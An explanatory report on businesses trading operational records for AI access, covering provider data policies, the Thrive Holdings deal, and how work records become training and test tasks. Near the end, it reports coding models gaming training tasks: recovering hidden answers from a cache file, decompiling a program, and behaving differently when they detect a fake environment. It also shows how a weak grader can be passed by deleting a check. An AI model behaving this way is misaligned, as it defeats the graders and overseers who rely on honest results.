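# Trading company data for AI access, and who ends up holding the data

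## What operational data is and why AI companies want it

In a data-for-access bargain, a business lets an artificial intelligence (AI) company learn from its data and is paid at least partly in access to AI tools, models or staff. The provider is the AI company that trains or supplies the model, and the customer firm is the business that uses the provider's tools and may hand over data. That data is operational data, meaning the records a firm produces by doing its work, such as emails, support tickets, code changes, transactions, and logs of who used which program and how.

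Until recently these records were valuable mainly because they helped the business run. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that demand from AI companies rose suddenly in 2025. Most accounts link the rise to AI companies now trying to build systems that carry out office work. The public internet has few examples of such work in progress.

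### The records and the parties

Willing (2026), in *Google’s $10MN Spirit Deal Reveals AI Is Putting a Price on Enterprise*, lists the records of a customer-service department: call recordings and transcripts, the notes staff make on each call, customer histories, support tickets, quality-assurance records, staffing data and internal knowledge bases. Micro1, a company that licenses business data for AI training, also asks firms for standard operating procedures, project histories and patterns of decision-making. A year of support tickets shows how staff handled refunds in practice, including cases the procedure manual did not foresee.

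Many customer firms never deal with an AI provider directly. They buy software from a vendor that has built the provider's model into its product through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. OpenAI's API customers in 2023 included Microsoft, Salesforce and Snapchat, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. A customer firm's records pass through the vendor's systems, so the vendor's contract with the provider may determine what the provider can do with them. In an economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a vendor that adapts one provider's AI model for its users gets better at adapting that particular model, which gives it a reason to stay with that provider.

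AI companies can also get operational data through brokers, who buy or license records from firms and pass them on, or advise firms on what they may sell. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) recounts WIRED's finding that brokers were approaching companies for documents, emails, tickets, workplace messages on Slack and sometimes call transcripts. Some brokers specialise in startups that are closing down. Brokers generally pay cash rather than offering AI access, so a firm can compare their offers with a data-for-access deal.

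Employees write most of these records but have the least say over them. Stenlund (2026), in the Swedish report *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, warns that staff may never learn that their employer has sold their messages. When Google bought the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines in 2026, the flight attendants' union objected that Google could draw inferences about its members even from anonymised data. Mary Fosse, who is sponsoring a Washington state bill on the subject, complained that current law lets employers treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Some employers also push staff to communicate in a form that AI systems can harvest, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026).

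### Why finished text is not enough

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match a body of examples more closely or score better on some test. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car. The data are sensor readings paired with what expert drivers did at each moment, and training estimates the parameters that best forecast the expert's next action. The finished car runs on the resulting forecasting rules and does not need the original recordings. Similarly, a provider that has trained a model on a firm's emails can delete the emails and keep what the model gained from them.

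The first large language models trained mostly on public text such as books, news articles, Wikipedia and Reddit threads, according to a Gizmodo report on startups selling their old messages. Such text suits a chatbot, which only has to produce an answer. An agent is a model that can act, usually by operating software. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent reads the current state of its surroundings, such as a file or a customer's account, takes an action that changes that state, reads the result and continues. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that later steps build on earlier ones. In a financial workbook, a value computed on one sheet may feed the calculations on another, so an agent's early mistake can cause errors throughout the workbook.

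Agents therefore need examples of the middle of a task, which published text tends to leave out. The best measurements come from science, where authors have unusually strong reasons to explain what they did. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and checked each against the text of the paper. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and only 37.3% of those for writing code. Authors also leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas, because a paper has to tell a coherent story. An agent with no record of these failures has to discover the same dead ends again, which is expensive. Across 24,008 agent runs on a set of research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

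Liu and colleagues then restored the missing material by repackaging papers with full specifications, code, raw results and a log of what the researchers had tried and abandoned. Agents working from these packages reproduced results 64.4% of the time, a modest gain over the 57.4% for agents working from the ordinary paper and its code. On open-ended tasks, the log of past failures sped agents up but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier researchers' path. Ordinary office work leaves far less in public than science does, so the gap there is presumably wider, though that is an extrapolation.

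A firm's own records can supply the steps. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, describes a typical case. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss possible causes on Slack, an email sets out the solution, and GitHub, a service for storing and tracking code, holds the change that fixed the fault. Each record is dull by itself, but together they come close to a trace, the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls, corrections and results in one piece of work. This one covers the complaint, the diagnosis, the repair and the handovers between them.

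These records also show whether work was judged acceptable, which is hard to learn elsewhere. Dong and colleagues observe that an agent working in the world has no automatic check on whether its action achieved what the user wanted. In a firm, the person responsible for the outcome rejects or repairs bad work. AI companies can use these records to build a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which an agent attempts tasks and trains on its scores. They can also use them to design the grader, which is the test, person or model that assigns the score.

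These are good reasons to expect operational data to be useful, but it is much less clear how much better it is than alternatives such as invented companies with invented inboxes. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing real and invented data. The loudest claims that real records are scarce come from brokers who earn money when firms sell them.

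### Three uses of a firm's data

A business that sends its data to a provider may be allowing any of three things, which people often confuse in public arguments about "AI using company data".

The provider can use the data to run the service for that firm. If an employee uploads a contract and asks for a summary, the provider's computers have to process the contract. The provider also stores some data. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain a customer's prompts and the model's responses. Certain customers can get approval to have their content left out of these logs. OpenAI also stores conversations or files for longer where a feature depends on them. None of this changes the model's parameters, and neither does retrieval, in which the model looks up a firm's documents when it answers a question.

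The provider can also adapt a model for that firm alone, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. OpenAI uses data uploaded for fine-tuning to customise the customer's own model and does not add it to its general training data, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its claims files gets a better claims model without improving the models its competitors use.

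The provider can instead train a model that it sells to everyone, which is the use that data-for-access deals are about. The claims files, or exercises built from them, help set the model's parameters, and any skill it picks up is available to every customer, including rival insurers.

The difference matters in practice because safeguards for one use do little for another. A firm may have negotiated prompt deletion of its logs but agreed to let the provider train on them first, and deletion does not remove what the model has already learned. In *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, Lorica (2026) sees contracts starting to split permission to use material "for AI" into separate permissions for training, retrieval and inference (running a finished model). For instance, an academic publisher recently opened some of its books to AI research tools for retrieval but expressly withheld the right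 to train on them.

### From free services to the 2023 default

Consumers have long exchanged their data for technology services. Gmail users are charged no fee, but as Jones and Tonetti put it, they pay in part by giving Google exclusive rights to the data they generate. Individual chatbot users are in much the same position. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) finds few rules that directly govern how AI companies use this data, which leaves users dependent on the companies' own promises. Individual users can't negotiate the standard terms, so they either accept them or go elsewhere.

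Data that a company sent through OpenAI's API before March 2023 could also have ended up in training. On 1 March 2023, the day it opened ChatGPT to outside developers through the API, OpenAI changed its policy to no longer train on API data unless the customer chose to share it. A TechCrunch report that day, *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, presented the change as a response to complaints from developers and users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave CNBC a similar reason: "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data". The policy still stands and also covers ChatGPT Team and ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions sold to organisations.

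OpenAI may therefore train on individuals' data until they object, but it needs businesses to agree first. A provider that needs a firm's consent has a reason to offer something in return, so the firm can trade its records. Before March 2023, API customers gave OpenAI their data by using the product, and had nothing left to sell to it.

The protection has limits. It is OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI can revise it. OpenAI's customer decides whether to opt in, so when a software vendor holds the account, the vendor decides. When an agent passes data to an outside service, that service's rules apply instead of OpenAI's.

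### Non-rival data and learning from customers

Data is non-rival, meaning that many parties can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti contrast it with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which others can't use once one person has. A firm could license the same ten thousand tickets to five providers and still have them all. It can also refuse to share its data, and Jones and Tonetti argue that firms will often hoard data for fear of helping a competitor.

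Across-customer learning happens when a provider uses data from some customers to improve its product for all of them. Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this across-user learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. They give the example of Google Maps, where each driver's movements improve the traffic forecast for all the others. Dong and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a code-completion model on corrections made by developers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and the gains carried over to outside users.

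Within-customer learning improves a product for one customer using only that customer's data. Hagiu and Wright's example is Google's Nest thermostat, which adjusts to the household that owns it without improving the thermostats in other homes. Fine-tuning a model for a single firm is within-customer learning, whereas training a general model on a firm's records is an attempt at across-customer learning.

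A data network effect is a loop in which more users bring more data, the data improves the product, and the better product brings more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI platforms this way. Hagiu and Wright (2021) point out in *Data-enabled learning* that the loop needs across-customer learning, in which one customer's data improves the product for others. With within-customer learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer. This can make the customer reluctant to leave, because a new supplier would have to start from nothing, but it gives no one else a reason to join.

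Trading company data for AI access raises three questions. The first is what the two sides exchange, since the customer still has the data it hands over and gets tools whose price the provider sets. The second is whether the trade entrenches anyone, so that a provider with many firms' records pulls ahead of rivals who lack them. Tom Chavez, an investor, thinks he has seen this before. In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026), he recalls begging media companies two decades ago not to hand over their advertising space, and says he now hears the same assurances that all will be well. The third question is who gains control of the records and of the agents that learn from them how a claims office or an engineering team should behave.

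## The forms a data-for-access bargain takes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not train on business customers' data by default, and neither does OpenAI. Either company can train on a firm's records only if the firm opts in or the records arrive through an account that this policy does not cover. Companies that sell business software have more freedom to use customers' data, because many of them write the permission into their standard terms. The arrangements range from a switch on a settings page to a deal in which an AI company becomes part-owner of the firms whose records it sees.

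### Free usage for shared traffic

OpenAI comes closest to publishing a set rate for exchanging data for access. In December 2024 it began offering free daily usage to organisations that shared their API inputs and outputs (what their software sends to a model and what the model returns). It first set an end date of 30 April 2025, then dropped that date in a notice to developers, *Good News! Extended*, and promised 30 days' warning before ending the offer.

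OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three kinds of data that an organisation's owner can currently choose to share, each with its own setting. The first is feedback. A member of staff who marks a model's answer as bad can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including any files. The second is fine-tuning data and evaluation data, the test cases a firm uses to check a model. The third is the inputs and outputs that pass between the firm's software and the model in everyday use.

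OpenAI gives customers free tokens, the fragments of text by which it measures and bills use, in exchange for their everyday traffic. Its larger customers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers for API accounts get a quarter of those amounts. The models in each group share one allowance, which resets at midnight UTC. OpenAI charges in full for any request that would cross the limit, so a firm that has used 975,000 of its million tokens and sends a request of 30,000 pays for all 30,000.

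OpenAI runs up to seven evaluations a week at no charge for firms that share them. It also discounts the cost of running a model adapted through reinforcement fine-tuning if the firm shares the training data. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader to score the model's attempts, so the shared material could show OpenAI how a firm tells good work from bad.

OpenAI caps the free tokens a firm gets each day, but once an owner switches on sharing for a project, it receives everything that project sends, including traffic the firm pays for after using up its allowance. A firm can limit this by enabling sharing for only some projects, but then only those projects earn tokens. OpenAI shows the offer only to organisations it selects. Other firms can still share their traffic, but they get nothing for it.

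OpenAI asks firms not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information in the data they share. Taken literally, this rules out most operational data. A support ticket usually contains a customer's details, and a company's internal discussion of a software fault is proprietary almost by definition. That leaves mostly material such as developers' test prompts or summaries of public documents. Some firms probably share more than they should, because the sharing setting covers whole projects and an owner may not know what every program in a project sends. Still, a provider that follows its own rule can't expect to receive many claims files this way.

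OpenAI also restricts sharing by some of the customers likely to have the richest records. Enterprise customers cannot share their everyday traffic, and accounts with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their content, cannot share any data. Firms that join must confirm that they have permission to pass the data on. This condition matters most for software vendors, whose API traffic contains text from their own customers.

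These terms allow the firm to give the same prompts to a competitor, although it can spend the free tokens only on OpenAI's models. The owner can switch sharing off at any time, but the terms include no promise to delete what the firm has already shared. Deletion would not undo any training already done on that data.

### Anthropic's Development Partner Program

Anthropic asks for one valuable kind of record. An organisation that joins its Development Partner Program lets Anthropic train on its sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits a company's files and runs commands. The model needs the developer's request, the relevant code and the results of each command to do its work, so the session includes all of these, along with the developer's corrections. A shared session is therefore a nearly complete record of the work.

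According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the data consists of Claude Code inputs and outputs sent through Anthropic's own API, and excludes a participating company's ordinary chat conversations and other API calls. Anthropic's *Data usage* adds that customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services cannot join. Anthropic's description of the programme does not include a request like OpenAI's to leave out proprietary information. Companies would find such a request hard to follow, because the sessions consist largely of work on their own code.

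Anthropic gave participants in its data-sharing programme a price discount until July 2025. Its current description of the programme lists no discount, credit or other payment. Anthropic describes joining as a way to improve Claude's coding for all users, so firms that refuse get the same improved model as firms that join. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that one firm's decision to share data affects firms that took no part in it. Without a payment, the programme is closer to a donation than a bargain, though a firm might still join because it wants Claude to improve at the kind of code it writes.

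The contract is broader than the help page. The clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic use "the data that Customer submits to the Services", including to train models, if the customer switches on the programme. It does not mention Claude Code. Anthropic may well keep to the help page's narrower description, but in a dispute a customer would normally have to rely on the contract. A customer that wants the limit to bind Anthropic would be wise to have it written into the contract.

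An administrator enrols the whole organisation, and Anthropic notifies all members. That gives developers more notice than employees often get when their employer sells old emails. The administrator can withdraw the organisation at any time, but Anthropic keeps the sessions it has already received for up to two years, compared with its standard 30 days for commercial customers. A firm that joins can still use other coding agents and share similar records with their makers.

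Individual developers can also send sessions to Anthropic when their employer has not joined. Claude Code's feedback command sends the full conversation, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years and may use to improve its products. A separate survey sometimes asks developers to let Anthropic look at their session. Anthropic keeps those transcripts for up to six months and promises not to train on them. Employers who know about these routes can switch both off.

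### Free tiers and personal accounts

A provider can also receive a firm's work through an account the firm does not control. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, when a privacy setting is on. Before September 2025 Anthropic trained only on data from users who had switched the setting on, but since then it has been able to train unless users switch it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

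Anthropic's commercial contracts keep customers' data out of training, but a paid Pro or Max subscription does not by itself. Suppose two engineers at the same company use Claude Code on the same files. One uses the company's API account, so Anthropic does not train on the session and normally deletes it after 30 days. The other uses a personal Max subscription with the training setting on, so Anthropic may train on the session and keep it for five years. The employer cannot see or change the second engineer's setting.

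How Google uses data from its Gemini API, which gives developers access to its models, depends on whether they pay. Under the terms in force in 2025, Google could use prompts and answers from the free tier to improve its products, and human reviewers could read some of them. It did not use paying customers' prompts this way. Google also warned free users against submitting confidential information, so, much like OpenAI, it limited what it could properly collect. A small firm that builds a prototype on the free tier could still end up testing it on real customer records.

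GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also relies on users to object. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains new terms on how the company may use data for training "if you do not opt out". Whether code written at work is used for training then depends largely on who holds the account and who notices the change.

The person with the account gets the tool, and the employer may get faster work. The employer has not agreed to any bargain, though, and often does not know that its records have moved, in which case it cannot ask for them back. It can block personal accounts on company machines or buy staff a commercial plan, but these steps only affect future work.

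Free access does not always involve a trade in data. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics a year of access roughly equal to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI said it would not train on their data and would give them privacy protections similar to those for business customers. A provider may have other reasons to give its product away, such as getting influential users into the habit of using it and earning their goodwill. Free access is therefore weak evidence of a data-for-access bargain unless the terms also allow training.

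### Training clauses in business software

Software vendors already hold much of a firm's operational data, because the firm keeps its sales records, project plans and support tickets in their products. Many signed their customers before generative AI became common. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that old clauses letting a vendor "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products can extend to AI training unless the customer negotiates a limit. PYMNTS also cites data from TermScout, which rates the fairness of technology contracts, showing that 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service required, compared with 63% across the market.

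Those figures overstate how many vendors train on customer records, because a right to use data beyond the service could cover only counting how often customers click on a feature. But the figures do show that broad data rights are common well beyond AI contracts, so customers who never discussed training may have agreed to terms that a vendor can read as allowing it. Regulators may not fully accept that reading.

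HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, discloses that it trains its own AI models on customer data by default. Some models learn from a single account, such as one that forecasts a customer's sales from its past deals. Others learn across many accounts, including models that detect spam or predict whether a deal will close. HubSpot says that the trained models do not contain or reproduce any customer's records, and that it does not let outside AI providers train on customer data. A rival using HubSpot will therefore not see a firm's contacts, but may get better predictions because the firm's deals helped train the model.

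The most senior administrators of a HubSpot account can opt out of AI training without losing any AI features, and HubSpot automatically excludes accounts that hold certain sensitive data. Because customers get the same features either way, HubSpot gives them nothing extra for their data and relies on them to leave the setting alone. The opt-out applies only to future training, since HubSpot cannot remove a customer's past data from models it has already trained.

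HubSpot has been stricter with other companies. Its announcement, *Our ecosystem vision for the agent era*, bars developers from using data they get through its APIs to train AI models, apart from legitimate uses for a single customer. It also confirms that customers own their data, but ownership may give them less control than it suggests. If a customer wanted an outside AI company to train a general model on its sales records, a developer who pulled those records through the API could be breaking HubSpot's terms. HubSpot thus keeps learning across customers for itself while limiting one way for others to do it, though the customer could still look for another way to export its records.

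Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira and the document-sharing program Confluence, gives customers different choices depending on what they pay. Its *Data contribution FAQs* announced that from 17 August 2026 the company would use customers' data to improve its products for all customers. Until then, it had used each customer's data to improve its products only for that customer.

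Atlassian divides the data into two kinds. In-app data is what users write, such as the text of a Confluence page or comments on a Jira task. Metadata covers measurements, such as the complexity of a page, and phrases that turn up across many customers' searches and chats with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. Atlassian removes names and other direct identifiers from both kinds and combines the data before using it. It also drops rare phrases that might reveal a particular customer.

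Atlassian lets every customer opt out of sharing in-app data, and sharing is off by default on the Premium and Enterprise plans. Only Enterprise customers can refuse to share metadata. Customers on the Free, Standard and Premium plans must share it unless Atlassian excludes them, for example because they are government bodies. In effect, a firm on a cheaper plan has to upgrade to Enterprise to withhold its metadata and gets nothing extra for sharing it, which reverses the usual bargain. An Enterprise customer that moves to a cheaper plan loses the metadata opt-out after 30 days' notice.

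Atlassian has separate settings for switching off its AI features and for refusing to share data, so a firm that disables AI may still contribute its records. The sharing also covers some connectors, which bring a firm's data from other programs into Atlassian's, so a firm could contribute records it created in another vendor's software.

Atlassian makes a stronger promise to departing customers than HubSpot does. It says that when a customer opts out or deletes a site, it will remove in-app data from its training datasets within 30 days and metadata within 90, and will retrain any models trained on the data. Retraining would remove the customer's contribution from the models, which most providers do not offer. Atlassian gives no deadline for the retraining, and a customer would struggle to check that it had happened.

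### Equity and engineers

Thrive Holdings buys accounting firms and IT services companies and rebuilds their work around AI. The investment firm Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest backers, created it in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had taken an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings and would place research, product and engineering teams inside the companies Thrive Holdings owns (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI paid no cash for the stake. In return, it supplied a dedicated research team and other resources, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025).

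Thrive wanted more than a licence to use a model. Anuj Mehndiratta, the Thrive partner who oversees the business, told Lamba and Hu that off-the-shelf tools had failed on complex, specialised tasks in its companies. The joint work relies on reinforcement learning, with accountants and IT specialists giving feedback on what the models do, so OpenAI can watch experts correct its models on real work. It would be hard to get data of the same quality from customers who simply turn on data sharing in their settings, because here staff on both sides work to produce it.

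The companies have said little about what OpenAI may do with the data. In the announcement, Joshua Kushner, who founded both Thrive firms, said the businesses bring "real-world data that can help improve models on specific tasks and capabilities". Mehndiratta said OpenAI would gain insights from seeing its models tested and refined, which could inform its wider research. Thrive went a little further, saying in a statement reported by TechInformed that both sides would train advanced models on company-specific data.

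Press reports go further. *OpenAI to Take Stake in Thrive Holdings* (Sun, 2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* article, reports that the deal gives OpenAI access to company data for training its models. A person close to Thrive told the newspaper that OpenAI would in effect become Thrive's "research arm". Jessica Davis, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Channel Dive that OpenAI could train on IT services data from Shield, Thrive's IT business, and would receive a share of Shield's revenue. Neither account quotes the contract, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

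These versions can all be true, because OpenAI could use the records to train models for Thrive's businesses alone or to improve the models it sells to everyone, including competing accountants. According to Lamba and Hu, Thrive owns the intellectual property and products that come out of the joint work. But even if Thrive owned all the code in a tax program, OpenAI could still use what it learned from building the program to improve its general models. The *Financial Times* report suggests the broader use, but this is uncertain without the contract.

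The deal also involves people who did not negotiate it. At the time, Thrive Holdings said its accounting and IT businesses served more than 10,000 customers. An accounting firm's records consist largely of its clients' records, so what OpenAI may lawfully see depends partly on what each firm has promised its clients.

The partnership is not exclusive, so Thrive can use other companies' models, including open-source ones. Thrive can stop using an OpenAI model, but leaving the partnership could be hard because OpenAI would presumably remain a part-owner and Thrive would lose engineers who know its systems. The parties have not published exit terms. Sun reports that OpenAI's stake grows as Thrive's companies succeed, which gives OpenAI a reason to help them even when they use a competitor's model. The data is hard to price because the stake also pays for OpenAI's staff and technology.

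By May 2026 the partners had a product, Tax AI. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from both companies built it for accountants at Crete, one of Thrive's businesses. They combined the accountants' expertise with a loop run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that the product could improve without engineers spending weeks on each batch of failures. The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* reports that the tax agents had processed more than 7,000 returns by August 2026. By then, Thrive owned more than 70 businesses, so any training right would now cover far more records.

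Other AI companies have adopted part of this model. OpenAI set up a joint venture called DeployCo with the investment firms TPG and Bain Capital, and Anthropic set up one called Ode with Blackstone. According to The Next Web, both ventures put engineers inside client companies as suppliers, whereas Thrive owns the companies where the engineers work. It mentions no right for either AI company to train on clients' records. Under the AI companies' usual business terms, clients would have to opt in to training, although a joint venture could write its own contract. Engineers who spend months inside a firm learn a good deal about its work even if no model trains on its files.

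### The five forms compared

| Form | Data that moves | What the firm gets | Exclusive? | How the firm leaves | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free usage for shared traffic (OpenAI) | API inputs and outputs, feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data; OpenAI asks for nothing confidential | Free daily tokens if eligible, seven free evaluation runs a week, cheaper use of some adapted models | No | The owner switches sharing off | Training already done; no deletion promise for shared data |
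| Development Partner Program (Anthropic) | Claude Code sessions | No payment since the discount ended in July 2025 | No | An administrator leaves the programme | Training already done; Anthropic keeps sessions for up to two years |
| Free tiers and personal accounts | Whatever staff or developers enter | The tool itself, often without the employer's knowledge | No | Each user changes a setting or moves to a commercial plan | Training already done; records the employer never knew had moved |
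| Training clauses in business software | Sales records, project data, searches and chats | Improved features, which customers who opt out also get | Usually no, but HubSpot limits training by outside developers | An administrator opts out; Atlassian lets only Enterprise customers refuse to share metadata | At HubSpot, anything already in a trained model; Atlassian promises to retrain |
| Equity and engineers (Thrive Holdings) | Accounting and IT records, expert feedback; extent of training rights undisclosed | OpenAI staff, models and technology, plus ownership of the joint products | No | No published terms | OpenAI's stake, and whatever its models and staff have learned |

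## How records of work are turned into agent skills

A provider that gets a firm's records through one of these deals still has to convert the messages and files into something a model can learn from. The login fault in 财联社's example, with its ticket, Slack discussion, code change and closing email, is simple enough to follow through each stage. Suppose that the login page rejected every email address with an apostrophe, and that an employee named O'Neill filed the ticket. The engineers blamed an expired password until one of them noticed the apostrophe and rewrote the rule that checks addresses.

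These records are stored in different programs, so the provider first has to work out which ones belong together. A ticket number quoted in the code change makes this easy. Without one, a person or another model has to match the records by name and time, and a wrong match produces an example in which the repair has nothing to do with the complaint.

### A demonstration to imitate

The simplest way to use the case is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. The provider splits the case into pairs, each matching what an engineer could see at some point with what the engineer did next. In an early pair, the model gets the ticket and has to produce the engineer's first question on Slack. In a later one, it gets the ticket, the discussion and the faulty code, and has to produce the new rule.

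Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answer more probable. The error for each word of that answer is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A word assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the error, while a word assigned one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the parameters most for the steps to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which here would probably be the jump from the password to the apostrophe.

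Ordinary office records omit parts of the demonstration. Slack may show that an engineer noticed the apostrophe, but not which files she opened or what she typed to confirm her guess. Sessions with a coding agent have fewer of these gaps. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, used such sessions to train the Grok 4.5 model jointly with the AI unit of SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor users' work with code, software tools and agents.

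GitHub ran into a limit of imitation while training the part of its Copilot assistant that suggests a developer's next edit. Examples of good edits could not explicitly teach the model what makes an edit bad. In O'Neill's case, the quickest repair is to delete the address check, which would let him in along with anybody who types nonsense. The engineers never tried that, so their records contain no example of the mistake. GitHub also had far more code without labelled edits than with them, and imitation could not make full use of the unlabelled code. To address both problems, GitHub built a grader and added reinforcement learning.

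Training by imitation still seems to prepare a model well for reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave a small open model, Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of extra training on code, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after the extra training, the higher the rewards it earned.

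### A task in a simulated workplace

A reinforcement learning environment needs a starting state, some tools and a grader. For O'Neill's ticket, the starting state is a copy of the website's code from the day before the repair, running on an isolated machine, with a user account in his name. The text of the ticket is the instruction. The tools are the ones the agent would have in real work. For example, Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Cursor trained it in environments that copy real Cursor sessions as closely as the company could manage.

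The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts. Suppose one of four attempts at O'Neill's ticket scores 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the successful attempt's steps more probable, in proportion to its lead of 0.75 over the average, and the failed attempts' steps less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.25. If all four attempts succeed, the scores no longer separate good steps from bad ones, and the model can learn little more from the task. Cursor had this problem with a later version of its model, which began to solve most of its training problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company selected and created harder tasks during training.

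The obvious grader for the ticket is a test that logs in with O'Neill's address. The test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, but it also passes if the model deletes the address check. Whoever writes the grader decides what counts as a repair, and a better grader would also test that malformed addresses are still rejected. The Slack discussion is useful here because an engineer may have mentioned that the check keeps out fake accounts, which nobody could learn from the code change alone.

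The provider also has to hide the answer. The original repair may survive in the code's history, and the closing email may describe it. Cursor found such leaks in tasks where it had removed a feature from a working program and asked Composer 2.5 to write it again. In one case the model recovered part of the deleted code by working backwards from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor also says that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that it would not use in the real product.

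Passing the tests is only part of what Cursor rewards. It adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x measures effort as a weighted total of the text the model produces, the tools it uses and the number of turns it takes, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for an effort of 3 and 18 points for an effort of 99, so 33 times the effort brings nine times the penalty. This discourages the model from wasting effort on a password reset but leaves it room to spend hours on an obscure fault.

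A single final score is a poor guide for training when an attempt runs to hundreds of steps. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly changes the score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. It calculated what the model would have done with the hint, then trained it to do the same without one. Workplace records could supply similar hints, since a reviewer's comment on one line of O'Neill's repair shows where the work went wrong.

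### A test item

The same ticket can also be used to test models. The provider keeps the starting state and the grader but never trains on the task, and uses it to compare models or decide whether a new version is ready for release. Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. In one item, the model gets a bug report of a few lines about a program that announced failure after its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the system's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs.

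Real requests are shorter than the ones benchmark designers write, and they require larger code changes. The median CursorBench task has a description of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks that Cursor compared it with. It also requires changes to 181 lines of code, while the median for two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used public test, is 7 to 10. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated business for training agents, told Forbes that models need the noise of real workplaces for accurate testing, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

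A test item loses its value once a model has trained on it. According to the Composer 2 report, OpenAI stopped reporting results on one version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference answers from memory. Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

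*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes how data, though considered non-rival, can become rival through contamination. Once several providers have trained on O'Neill's ticket, nobody can use it to compare those providers' models fairly. A firm that has sold its records widely may therefore have little to offer a provider that wants a clean test.

### What de-identification removes

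Sellers of staff records usually have to remove personal details first. In the Spirit Airlines sale, an independent body must delete names, email addresses and other identifying information from the emails and Teams messages. Google chooses and pays that body, according to 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026).

If the cleaning program replaces O'Neill's address with "user417", it removes the apostrophe that caused the fault. The rebuilt environment then lets user417 log in straight away, and the demonstration shows engineers repairing something that works. A careful program would preserve the fault by using another name with an apostrophe, such as D'Arcy, but only if it had already identified the apostrophe as important.

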